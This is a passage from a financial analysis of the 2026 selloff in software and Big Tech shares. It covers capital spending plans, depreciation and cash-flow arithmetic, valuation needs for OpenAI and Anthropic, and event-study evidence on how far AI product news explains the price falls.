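Results through the autumn favored Dempsey's view. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, third-quarter revenue grew 10% overall and 9% in legal. It raised its full-year growth forecast from about 8% to between 8.5% and 9%, though it had removed its print business from the calculation and left the forecast for its three main divisions unchanged. Koopman (2026) reported in *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* that RELX's underlying revenue rose 7% in the first nine months and its legal revenue rose 10%, as law firms made more use of its AI research tools.

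These figures rule out a rapid loss of customers. They are weaker evidence about long-term growth, because 88% of Thomson Reuters' revenue was recurring.

Thomson Reuters shares recovered more than those of HCL Technologies, an Indian IT firm. Thomson Reuters traded at $118.11 in early November, according to InTickers' *Thomson Reuters Corporation (TRI) Stock Analysis*, compared with about $90 during the fall on 3 February and roughly $109 the day before. It was still more than 10% below its price at the start of the year. HCL, which sells engineers' time and has no database comparable to Thomson Reuters', was still below its February price in December. The difference is what one would expect if proprietary data offers some protection and billing by the hour offers little, though two companies on different stock exchanges are too few to prove this.

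## Big Tech's 2026 spending plans and the doubts about their return

As investors sold software shares, they also lost confidence in the companies that spend the most on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (Big Tech) reported results between 28 January and 5 February. Three announced record plans for capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips.

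| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Share price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | About $200 billion | Down 11% after hours on 5 February, and about 7% during trading the next day |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175–185 billion | Down as much as 8% on 5 February before closing flat, then down 3% during trading the next day |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | Up 10%, but lost the gain by 6 February |
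| Microsoft | $65 billion to nearly $120 billion, depending on the count | No calendar-year figure | Down 10% on 29 January, and 18% by 6 February |

Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026) gave their spending plans in their results, and Constellation Research's *Alphabet plots massive CapEx increase for 2026* reported Alphabet's. Most of the figures for share-price moves come from The Irish Times and Reuters' *Big Tech’s $600 billion spending plans exacerbate investors’ AI headache* (2026).

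Amazon's plan was $50 billion higher than analysts had expected. The midpoint of Alphabet's range was about $60 billion above the average forecast, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars*. Over two days, during the worst week for software shares, investors learned of roughly $110 billion of unexpected spending.

### Why the totals run from $610 billion to $660 billion

Microsoft's financial year starts in July, and the company gave no figure for calendar 2026, so every published total includes an estimate for Microsoft. The Decoder used $105 billion, the average of analysts' forecasts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives $140 billion or more. Leases probably explain much of the difference, because only some counts include equipment that Microsoft leases.

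The totals also depend on whether each company's range is counted at its midpoint or its top. The plans of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta add up to $505 billion at the midpoints and $520 billion at the top. Adding $105 billion to the first figure gives The Decoder's total of $610 billion, and adding $140 billion to the second gives The Irish Times's $660 billion. *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) puts the total at "more than" $630 billion, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) puts it at about $650 billion.

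Planned spending grows at a similar rate whichever total is used, by about 70% from 2025 in The Decoder's figures and about 60% in The Irish Times's. None of the totals is only for AI, because Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites.

### What investors objected to

Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet lost a combined $900 billion in market value. Amazon and Alphabet accounted for about $260 billion of that and Microsoft for the rest, although Microsoft had not announced a spending plan for the year. Its quarterly spending on data centers had risen 66%, while its cloud business, which rents out computing power and software over the internet, had grown slightly more slowly than expected. It had also disclosed how much of its future business depended on OpenAI.

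Share prices sometimes rose despite higher spending plans. Meta planned to increase its capex by 73% at the midpoint of its range, compared with 56% for Amazon, but its shares rose 10% because it could show that AI was making its advertising more effective. They lost that gain in the wider selloff. Apple, whose capex is only about $12 billion a year, gained 7.5% after its results. The chipmaker Nvidia rose 7% on 6 February.

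Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Angelo that the shareholders' complaint was "you're investing all our money". They wanted some of the cash back, but the spending plans left very little to return.

### How capex reaches profit and cash flow

When a company buys a server, the full price comes out of its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) immediately. But the company deducts the price from its profit over the years it expects to use the server, and each year's deduction is called depreciation.

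Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers with its own cash.

| | Servers last five years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid at the start | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Depreciation each year | $20 billion | $33 billion |
| Value left in the accounts after three years | $40 billion | Nothing |
| Cash the servers must bring in each year for a 10% return | $26 billion | $40 billion |

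The last row is the cash left after paying for electricity and other running costs. If the company assumes the servers will last five years but they turn out to be worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $40 billion. It will also have overstated its earlier profits by $13 billion a year.

Depreciation also builds up. A company that spends $100 billion every year on servers, and depreciates them over five years, deducts $20 billion in the first year, $40 billion in the second and $100 billion from the fifth year on. Profit therefore looks strongest early in a spending boom, when the company has yet to deduct most of the cost.

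Amazon's net profit rose 31% to $77.7 billion in 2025, while its free cash flow fell 71% to $11.2 billion. The company took in $139.5 billion of cash from operations and spent $128.3 billion of it on property and equipment, but deducted only $65.8 billion for depreciation and similar charges when calculating profit.

A $200 billion budget would exceed Amazon's 2025 operating cash flow by about $60 billion. If that cash flow grew by 20% again, as it did in 2025, Amazon would still be about $33 billion short. A company can cover such a gap by using savings, borrowing, selling new shares or stopping share buybacks.

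Amazon had already raised $15 billion of long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025. Meta borrowed $30 billion in the same quarter, doubling its long-term debt to $58.7 billion. It bought back no shares that quarter, after spending $26 billion on buybacks earlier in the year. Meta had $81.6 billion in cash and securities, but the midpoint of its 2026 spending range was $9 billion more than the cash its operations had generated in 2025.

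### Slow revenue, aging chips and a few large customers

The doubters thought revenue was growing too slowly to justify the spending. The four companies' combined revenue had risen 14% in 2025, and they planned to increase capex by at least 60%. On the terms in the table, $650 billion of five-year servers would have to bring in about $170 billion a year after running costs. That figure overstates what the companies needed, because part of the money pays for buildings that last for decades, but there was still a large gap between the income needed and the growth in profit. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, made an operating profit of $45.6 billion in 2025, after depreciation, only $5.8 billion more than the year before.

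Dec Mullarkey of the fund manager SLC Management told the Financial Times that higher capex "telegraphs that it may take longer for AI strategies to play out". Investors acted both on this concern and on the fear that AI was about to replace software, although the two are hard to reconcile.

Chips might also lose their value sooner than the companies assume in their accounts. Amazon said that Trainium4, an AI chip due in 2027, would do one common type of AI calculation six times as fast as Trainium3, which customers were just starting to use. Once customers can rent the newer chip, they have little reason to keep paying the same price for Trainium3.

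Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, and the company assumes they last about six years. At that share, $200 billion of capital spending would include $130 billion of such equipment. Depreciation on it would be about $22 billion a year over six years, or $43 billion a year over three. Alphabet's profit in 2025 was $132 billion, so wrongly assuming a six-year life would be expensive but not ruinous, unless the company repeated the mistake for several years.

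Amazon's figures also contain some evidence that chips do not age rapidly. Customers had reserved all of its Trainium2 capacity even though the newer Trainium3 was already available. But computing power was scarce in February, and older chips will be harder to rent out once supply catches up with demand.

The dependence on a few customers was clearest at Microsoft. OpenAI, a startup that had to keep raising money to pay its bills, accounted for 45% (about $281 billion) of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts. Shares of Oracle, which also relied on OpenAI for much of its future cloud business, fell 18% in five days.

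The Decoder pointed out that Big Tech also invests in some of these customers. A startup can spend that money on its investor's cloud services, and the revenue helps justify building more data centers. Amazon, for example, owns part of Anthropic and built it a cluster of 500,000 Trainium2 chips. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a net profit of $30.3 billion, which included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its investments in Anthropic. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose a large customer and much of that gain.

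### Order backlogs, cloud growth and shortages

The companies replied that customers had already ordered much of the capacity. Google Cloud's backlog grew 55% in three months to $240 billion, according to Barchart's *Alphabet Beats on Earnings, Announces Big A.I. Spending Increase*. Even without OpenAI, Microsoft had about $344 billion of signed contracts. Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than forecasts, but their value depends on customers' ability to pay, and investors cannot judge from the size of a backlog how profitable the work will be.

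Cloud revenue also grew quickly in the last quarter of 2025, rising 48% at Google, 26% at Microsoft and 24% at AWS, which was AWS's fastest growth in 13 quarters. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had been short of computing capacity even as it added more, so growth might have been faster with more data centers. Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, told Angelo that the shortage had moved from chips to energy and then to buildings. He thought other buyers, including governments, would take any excess capacity.

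But backlogs covered only part of the spending. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the money would also pay for computing at Google DeepMind, its AI lab, and for improvements to advertising, according to heise online's *Alphabet’s revenue continues growing and announces record investment in AI cloud*. Meta had no comparable cloud business, so it had to earn its return mainly from advertising.

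### The July fall

The plans grew during the year. By the end of July, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $130–145 billion. Analysts on average expected the four companies to spend a combined $724 billion in 2026 and nearly $950 billion in 2027, according to *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026).

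Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% on 23 July, after it raised its spending plan and reported an 82% rise in cloud revenue. In February the shares had closed flat after it raised planned spending by much more and reported slower cloud growth. The main difference in July was that Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since it listed in 2004. Jason Lemire, a fund manager, said investors' attitude to capital spending "used to be the more the better".

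An index of the "Magnificent Seven" (the four Big Tech companies plus Apple, Nvidia and Tesla) fell 4.8% that day, its worst day since April 2025. By then Microsoft was down 21% for the year and Meta 9.8%, while Amazon was little changed. Apple, which had a small AI budget, was up 23%.

### Third-quarter results

In the third quarter the four companies spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

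| July to September 2026 | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | $30.7 billion | 103% | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | None reported | – | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

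Amazon's and Alphabet's capex figures come from Fitzgerald. The free cash flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

These results weaken the argument that revenue was growing too slowly. The three cloud businesses together took in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, and growth at AWS and Google Cloud was much faster than in February. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's operating profit for the quarter rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. That $6.4 billion quarterly increase was larger than the increase for the whole of 2025. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the results call that customers were taking capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

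Some of the growth is weaker than it looks. Google had begun selling its own AI chips to outside customers, which brings in one-time revenue rather than the monthly payments it gets from cloud customers. Microsoft's backlog was up 73% over the year to $677 billion, but only about 8% from the $625 billion it had reached before the February selloff. AWS's backlog had more than doubled in a year to $578 billion, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

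Meta's results are harder to interpret because it took a $9.9 billion charge for legal costs. Without that charge, its operating profit rose about 11% while revenue rose 26%, and its operating margin fell from 40% to about 35%. Costs were rising faster than sales even at the company whose AI spending investors had welcomed in January.

The doubts about cash proved better founded. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's was −$42.4 billion, although its operating cash flow grew by 29%. Jassy told investors "We can fund this plan" and forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

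Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Its third-quarter capital spending equaled 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). A $5.2 billion European Union fine and a build-up of chips for sale also reduced its free cash flow.

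Alphabet will struggle to cut spending quickly if demand disappoints. It had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mainly for leases that had not yet begun. Some of these commitments run beyond 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Borrowing had also become more expensive. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5.3% in October, its highest since 2002 (AP, *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years*, 2026).

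Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day ever, and the company lost nearly $500 billion of market value, according to Miller (2026), *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*. Capital spending was one reason. Another was that revenue from Google Search grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and some investors feared that AI was taking searches away from Google. Amazon fell about 7% in after-hours trading that evening, after it also gave a cautious forecast for holiday sales.

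Investors received Microsoft's results better, partly because of its positive cash flow. But part of the improvement came from delayed spending. Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter and spent $45.2 billion because some suppliers delivered capacity late. It cut its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion for the same reason. The four companies' plans then totaled $720–740 billion.

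Alphabet and Amazon said they would spend significantly more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought a combined total of $1 trillion was likely. The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for a group of six companies (Big Tech, Oracle and SpaceX), with no recovery until about 2029.

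## Whether AI can both disappoint investors and destroy software firms

In February 2026 investors sold Big Tech shares because they feared AI would earn too little to justify its cost, and software shares because they feared it would work so well that customers would stop paying for software. Both fears can be reasonable, though several analysts argued that one had to be wrong. An AI product can take a software company's customers without earning much for the companies that paid to develop and run it.

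### Vivek Arya's objection

*The tech stock free fall doesn't make any sense* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a note that Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya and his team sent to clients on 3 February, the day the plugins set off the selling. The team thought investors were assuming two outcomes that "cannot occur at once": that returns on AI spending would be too weak for the spending to keep growing, and that companies would adopt AI so widely that established software became obsolete.

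Arya was defending chip shares, which were falling along with software shares. He argued that if AI replaces software, someone has to buy the chips that AI runs on, so bad news for Salesforce should not hurt Nvidia. He expected AI capital spending to quadruple to $1.2 trillion by 2030. He also thought shortages of power, land and data-center buildings would stop companies from building too much.

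This is a good argument for chipmakers, whose customers pay for the chips whether or not they earn a return on them. Big Tech's shareholders have no such protection. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (2026), an article on the selloff, extends the argument to them. It argues that if AI is replacing business software at scale, the companies that own the data centers must be earning extraordinary returns. This does not follow, because the savings from replacing software may go to someone else.

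### The "doom loop"

A doom loop is normally a process in which each loss causes the next. The phrase appeared in the headline of a 15 February Bloomberg article by Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*. They quoted Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at Ameriprise, who thought investors would not easily "snap out of the doom loop".

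In their article, Wittenstein and Vlastelica presented two separate fears that were "increasingly at odds". Saglimbene meant a gloomy mood that would lift once investors saw that the companies were not going out of business. Neither the article nor Saglimbene described an actual loop. Julia Wang of Nomura, also quoted in the article, agreed with Arya, saying the two fears "can't be true at the same time".

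CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the scenario that unsettled investors on 23 February, does contain a feedback loop:

1. AI improves, and companies need fewer office workers.
2. The companies lay off staff and spend part of the savings on more AI.
3. The laid-off workers spend less, so businesses that sell to consumers lose revenue.
4. Those businesses protect their profits by buying more AI and laying off more staff.

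In the scenario, software companies are caught in this loop. ServiceNow's large clients cut 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their licenses. ServiceNow then lays off its own employees and spends the savings on AI. But Nvidia keeps reporting record revenue as the economy weakens, so the scenario reflects only the fear that AI works too well.

The loop also depends on what happens to the savings. In Citrini's example, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. That leaves $15 million for shareholders or customers, and the larger AI budget is income for suppliers and their staff. Total spending falls only if these recipients spend less of the money than the laid-off workers would have. Citrini called its work a scenario, not a prediction. According to Fortune (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that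 Citrini misunderstood both economics and how quickly companies adopt new technology.

Other analysts did see how one fear could add to the other. In *‘Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,’ BofA says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Bank of America's European strategists had warned that job losses caused by AI could reduce Big Tech's advertising revenue, which depends on consumers having money to spend. They also recommended holding fewer chip shares, less than three weeks after Arya had defended those shares.

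The economist Ed Yardeni wrote in a note that AI can write AI code, so it "can feed on itself" and quickly make existing AI hardware and models obsolete (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout*). On that view, the faster AI improves, the greater the threat to software companies and the less time Big Tech has to recover the cost of its chips.

### Useful AI that earns its owners little

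Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for a software seat, and an AI agent that costs $20 a month to run can do the same work. If only one company sells such an agent, it can charge almost $100 and keep nearly $80. If several companies sell equally good agents, competition might push the price down to $25. The AI company then keeps $5 and the customer saves $75. In both cases, the software company loses $100 a month in revenue.

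The software market is also small compared with Big Tech's spending. Worldwide SaaS spending was $318 billion in 2025. If AI agents replaced a third of it at a quarter of the price, software companies would lose $106 billion in yearly revenue and AI companies would gain about $27 billion. Big Tech would need up to $170 billion a year to earn a 10% return on its 2026 capex alone. AI could therefore ruin many software companies and still recover only a small part of its cost from their former customers. It may still pay for itself, since it also earns money from programming, advertising and other work.

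### Who keeps the gains when models improve

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify the valuations at which investors bought their shares, which were $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years, starting from an annualized $24 billion at OpenAI and $47 billion at Anthropic. Both companies lose cash at first, but their cash margin (the share of revenue they keep as cash) rises steadily to a mature level. After year ten, cash flow grows by 2% a year. Peterson then finds the revenue growth rate at which the present value of all future cash flow equals the valuation.

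| | Reference case | Favorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 15% | 10% |
| Cash margin in year ten | 25% | 40% |
| Revenue OpenAI needs in year ten | $1.32 trillion | $347 billion |
| Revenue Anthropic needs in year ten | $1.47 trillion | $386 billion |
| Combined revenue needed | $2.79 trillion | $733 billion |
| Yearly growth needed (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 49%, 41% | 31%, 23% |
| Combined share of a $5 trillion market | 56% | 15% |

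The $5 trillion is assumed worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036. The research firm Gartner forecasts about $1 trillion for 2026, though it defines the market differently. Some of the spending will go to companies that build products on top of the models. If model makers received 80% of the total, OpenAI and Anthropic would need about 70% of the model makers' share in the reference case. Peterson calls these conditions demanding but possible. At the higher valuations investors were discussing by October, the two companies would need $5.37 trillion in the reference case, more than the whole assumed market.

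Peterson gives several reasons why model makers may not keep the gains from better models. One is that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, such as factories or a distribution network. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and the companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share.

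Customers can also switch to cheaper models or use models more efficiently, so usage can grow much faster than revenue. On the cloud platform Vercel, the volume of work that OpenAI's models handled nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at list prices rose only about 15%. These figures cover only one month on one platform.

Peterson's calculation shows what would have to happen for the valuations to make sense, but not who is gaining. It also covers OpenAI and Anthropic rather than Big Tech, which rents computing power to both companies and owns shares in them. Big Tech could profit even if OpenAI and Anthropic earn little, as long as those two can still pay their bills.

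Share prices offer some evidence of who investors think will gain. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the effects of two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, was far cheaper than its US rivals, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was nearly as good as the best US models but not especially cheap. Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6% after its release, while those of the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35% and 17%.

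Taboga concludes that rival models shift profits from some AI companies to others rather than eliminating those profits, and that companies with their own distribution, data and customer relationships are better protected. Many established software companies also have these advantages. Other news also moved markets on both occasions, including company results and, in July, the war with Iran, so the share price falls do not show the effect of each model alone.

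Nvidia's later results support Arya's view of chips. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. The leading US labs, however, lost share on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives users access to many AI models. Their closed models fell from 64% of usage in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, although the amount of usage grew nearly fortyfold.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used OpenRouter data to identify the companies whose shares tended to rise most when AI use grew. Over the five days around a major model release, these shares beat those with the weakest link to AI use by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.9% and weakened the evidence for it. The link between AI use and share prices was most positive in retail. Retailers mostly buy AI rather than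 sell it, so this fits the idea that AI's customers keep some of the gains, but it does not prove that AI raised retailers' profits. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and software developers are probably overrepresented among its users.

### How uncertainty can lower both groups

Investors who don't know how good AI will become can reasonably mark down both groups. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes. If AI proves strong, Big Tech shares gain 20% and software shares lose 40%. If it proves weak, Big Tech shares lose 30% and software shares gain 10%. The expected change is the average of the two:

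- Big Tech: (20% − 30%) ÷ 2 = −5%
- Software: (−40% + 10%) ÷ 2 = −15%

An investor who does this calculation will want to pay less for both, without believing that AI will be strong and weak at once. This is true even if the two outcomes are not equally likely.

| Chance that AI proves strong | Expected change, Big Tech | Expected change, software |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −25% | +5% |
| 20% | −20% | 0% |
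| 40% | −10% | −10% |
| 50% | −5% | −15% |
| 60% | 0% | −20% |
| 80% | +10% | −30% |

Both groups lose value if the chance of strong AI is between 20% and 60%, because the possible losses in the example are larger than the possible gains. If each group stood to gain or lose 30%, one would rise whenever the other fell.

Losses could well have exceeded gains in February because prices already assumed so much success. Pringle reported that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients that, as recently as October, markets had been pricing in a world where "almost every tech company would come out a winner". Suppose investors in October saw a 50% chance of a third outcome, in which Big Tech gained 5% and software 15%, and a 25% chance of each of the other two. The expected change for both groups would then be zero, so October's prices would be fair. If investors later ruled out the third outcome, they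 would mark Big Tech down by 5% and software by 15%.

Reid thought some of the selling outside technology was overdone. He expected that even the end of 2026 would be too early to identify the long-term winners and losers with confidence.

### Different investors and different years

Share prices also reflect the decisions of many investors who disagree with one another. In February, Bank of America surveyed 162 fund managers who together oversaw $440 billion (Masoni, 2026, *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting*). About 35% said companies were investing too much, the highest share in two decades of data, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026). Yet the managers as a group were more optimistic than at any time since June 2021. Some investors could have sold Amazon because of its spending while others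 sold Salesforce because of Claude, though the survey does not show whether the same people sold both.

An investor can also hold both fears at once if they concern different years. Much of a software company's value comes from profits expected more than ten years ahead, so its share price falls now if investors expect AI to replace its products in the late 2030s. But most servers bought in 2026 will have worn out by then, so their owners will gain nothing from them when that happens.

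Christopher Dembik of Pictet Asset Management held a similar view. He told Paperjam (2026) that investors' confidence in 10 to 15 years of predictable software revenue had "vanished almost overnight". But he said most companies were still reluctant to invest in AI tools because they could not yet see a short-term return.

An investor can consistently worry about two risks that are unlikely to occur together. Bank of America's European strategists, for example, described both disappointing AI spending and damage to software companies as risks. These views would contradict each other only if one investor were certain of both outcomes for the same use of AI over the same period. An investor could not consistently be sure that companies will barely use AI agents for customer service before 2030 and that those agents will have replaced most customer-service software by then.

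## How much of the fall AI news explains

On 6 February, *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the fall in software shares to the Cowork plugins. Reuters' *Claude Cowork AI Agent Deepens Software Sector Selloff* (2026) more cautiously reported that some investors saw the plugins as the main cause. The plugins probably caused most of the fall on 3 February. But the software index lost nearly $1.1 trillion in seven sessions, and only about a quarter of that loss came on 3 and 4 February.

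### How an event study works

Economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They take a period before the news, often about 100 trading days, and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. This gives two numbers. Beta is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and alpha is its average daily gain or loss when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the part of the share's return that these two numbers do not predict:

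abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

On 23 February, for example, the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the software fund IGV by about 4.8%. Borri and colleagues estimate a beta of 1.15 for a portfolio of about 142 SaaS companies. If IGV has the same beta and an alpha of zero, its abnormal return that day was

−4.8% − (0 + 1.15 × −1%) = −3.65%.

The market's fall therefore explains a little over one percentage point of IGV's loss. The rest came from something that hurt software more than other shares, but the calculation does not show what it was.

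Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days around the news and divide the total by its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the total. If the result, called a t-statistic, is above 2 or below −2, they usually conclude that chance alone is unlikely to explain the total.

The method measures only the surprise in the news. If investors already half expected Anthropic to sell a legal product, part of the effect was in share prices before the plugins came out. Alpha can also make the method understate AI's effect on shares that have been falling for months. If a share lost 0.2% a day during the estimation period, the method treats a loss of 0.6% over three days as normal, even if fear of AI caused the earlier fall.

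### Overlapping news

Several kinds of news reached investors within days of one another.

| Date | AI products | Company news | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 January | – | Microsoft and ServiceNow results | – |
| 30 January | Cowork plugins | – | End of the gold and silver rally, around this date |
| 4 February, evening | – | Alphabet's spending plan | – |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Amazon's spending plan, after the close | US job cuts and jobless claims |
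| 23 February | Anthropic's COBOL post | – | Citrini's scenario, new US tariff |
| 24 February | Cowork partnerships | – | – |

A three-day window around the plugins' release on Friday 30 January would include Thursday's 10% fall in Microsoft's shares and end on Monday, before the main selling. A window that ended five trading days after the release would include Tuesday's fall, but it would also include Alphabet's and Amazon's spending plans, two new AI models and the jobs data.

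Thursday 5 February is especially hard to interpret. Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) attributed that day's fall in financial-services shares to the new Claude model, but investors were also reacting to the plan Alphabet had announced the evening before. Amazon didn't announce its plan until after the market closed, so that plan can't have caused the day's fall.

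Tuesday 3 February is easier to interpret because there was less competing news. A 1% fall in the whole market would have explained only about 1.15 points of the 6% loss in Goldman Sachs' group of software shares. Most shares in the S&P 500 rose, and the heaviest losses, at companies such as LegalZoom and Thomson Reuters, are consistent with the plugins being the cause. Bad economic news or a general shortage of cash among investors would probably not have hit legal publishers hardest. This is only a rough comparison, and neither of the two event studies that cover early 2026 tests 3 February.

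### Companies that maintain old software

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) tested how shares responded to news that AI could modernize old code. The sample has 31 companies: 8 vendors that maintain or modernize old systems, 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems, and 7 large software and infrastructure companies as controls. Gong measured abnormal returns against the controls rather than the stock market as a whole, so the controls' average abnormal return is zero by definition.

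Each result covers three trading days, from the day before the event to the day after.

| Event | Vendors | Financial users |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on Claude Code for service firms | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: the day after IBM's fall | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

Vendors lost the most around 24 February, falling 6.4% relative to the controls, as one would expect if investors thought AI would take over the vendors' work. But about 5.5 points of that loss came on 23 February, when Anthropic's COBOL post, Citrini's scenario and the new tariff all affected the market. Over 24 and 25 February alone, vendors lost only 0.9% and financial users gained 0.3%.

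Benzinga's *Anthropic's 'Cowork' Update Ignites Enterprise Software Stock Rally* (2026) reported that several software and data companies' shares jumped the next day, 24 February, after Anthropic announced its partnerships. Gong's three-day window therefore includes both an announcement that frightened investors and one that reassured them.

The financial users' losses are also hard to explain by AI modernization alone. Cheaper modernization should lower banks' and insurers' costs, yet their shares fell in all three windows. Gong suggests that by March investors were worried that reorganizing around AI would be disruptive. The tariff and Citrini's forecast of mass unemployment are at least equally plausible explanations for the February loss.

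The evidence that vendors did worse than the controls is borderline. After allowing for how often each company's filings mentioned old technology, Gong found a gap of 2.6 points, with a t-statistic of −1.95. Those mentions had no clear link to returns. With only eight vendors, one company falling 13%, as IBM did, would lower the group's average by about 1.6 points.

The choice of benchmark is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to the wider selloff. The method compares vendors' shares with those of software companies, so it subtracts any loss that AI news causes to both. Trading volume rose about as much at the software companies as at the vendors, which suggests that the news affected them too. Gong, who calls the exercise exploratory, can show that vendors fell further than software companies but not how much AI news hurt software companies.

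### Model releases and AI use

Borri and colleagues found that shares strongly linked to AI use outperformed weakly linked shares around 29 major model releases. A strong link to AI use is not the same as being at risk from AI. For example, the software company AppLovin has the strongest link in the S&P 500.

The paper's list of releases includes Claude Opus 4.6 but not Cowork or its plugins. The result is also an average over almost two years, so it is weak evidence about any one week in February. Some of the gap opened before the releases, either because investors anticipated them or because other news moved the same shares. Outside the weeks with major releases, the strongly linked shares still outperformed by 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% over all weeks.

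They also tested whether SaaS shares moved with growth in AI use, and found no clear link over the whole sample. But in the last quarter of the data, early 2026, SaaS shares tended to do better in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of typical weekly variation, went with a return about one percentage point higher.

This is the opposite of what to expect if investors sold software shares whenever customers used more AI. But a quarter has only about 13 weeks, too few to rely on. Investors could also have welcomed growing AI use and still sold software shares when Anthropic showed that its agent could do legal work.

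### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The February selloff differed from the market's response to the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 mainly in which companies' shares fell most. In February, the heaviest losses were among companies whose products AI might replace. Chipmakers lost most after DeepSeek R1, and rival Chinese AI companies lost most after Kimi K3. Taboga found that the S&P 500 fell 1.5% around each of the two releases.

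Investors took several days to respond to DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, so the delay between the plugins' release and the selling on 3 February was not unusual. Taboga's figures are raw price changes, and he warns against treating them even as upper limits on the models' effects.

### Earnings, valuations and interest rates

Disappointing results explain some individual falls, especially Microsoft's, but forecasts for the sector were not collapsing. ABN AMRO's *Software stocks tumble as investors hit AI panic button* judged expectations for 2026 revenue and earnings to be solid and attributed the selling mainly to sentiment. In March, Goelzer's *Software Companies May Have to Rewrite Their Future* (2026) found that earnings estimates for many software companies had continued to rise. However, forecasts for one year cannot show that investors were wrong about later years.

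Goelzer, an investment adviser, also noted that growth in the number of seats had begun to slow as employers hired less. That could lower software revenue even if no customer replaced a product with AI.

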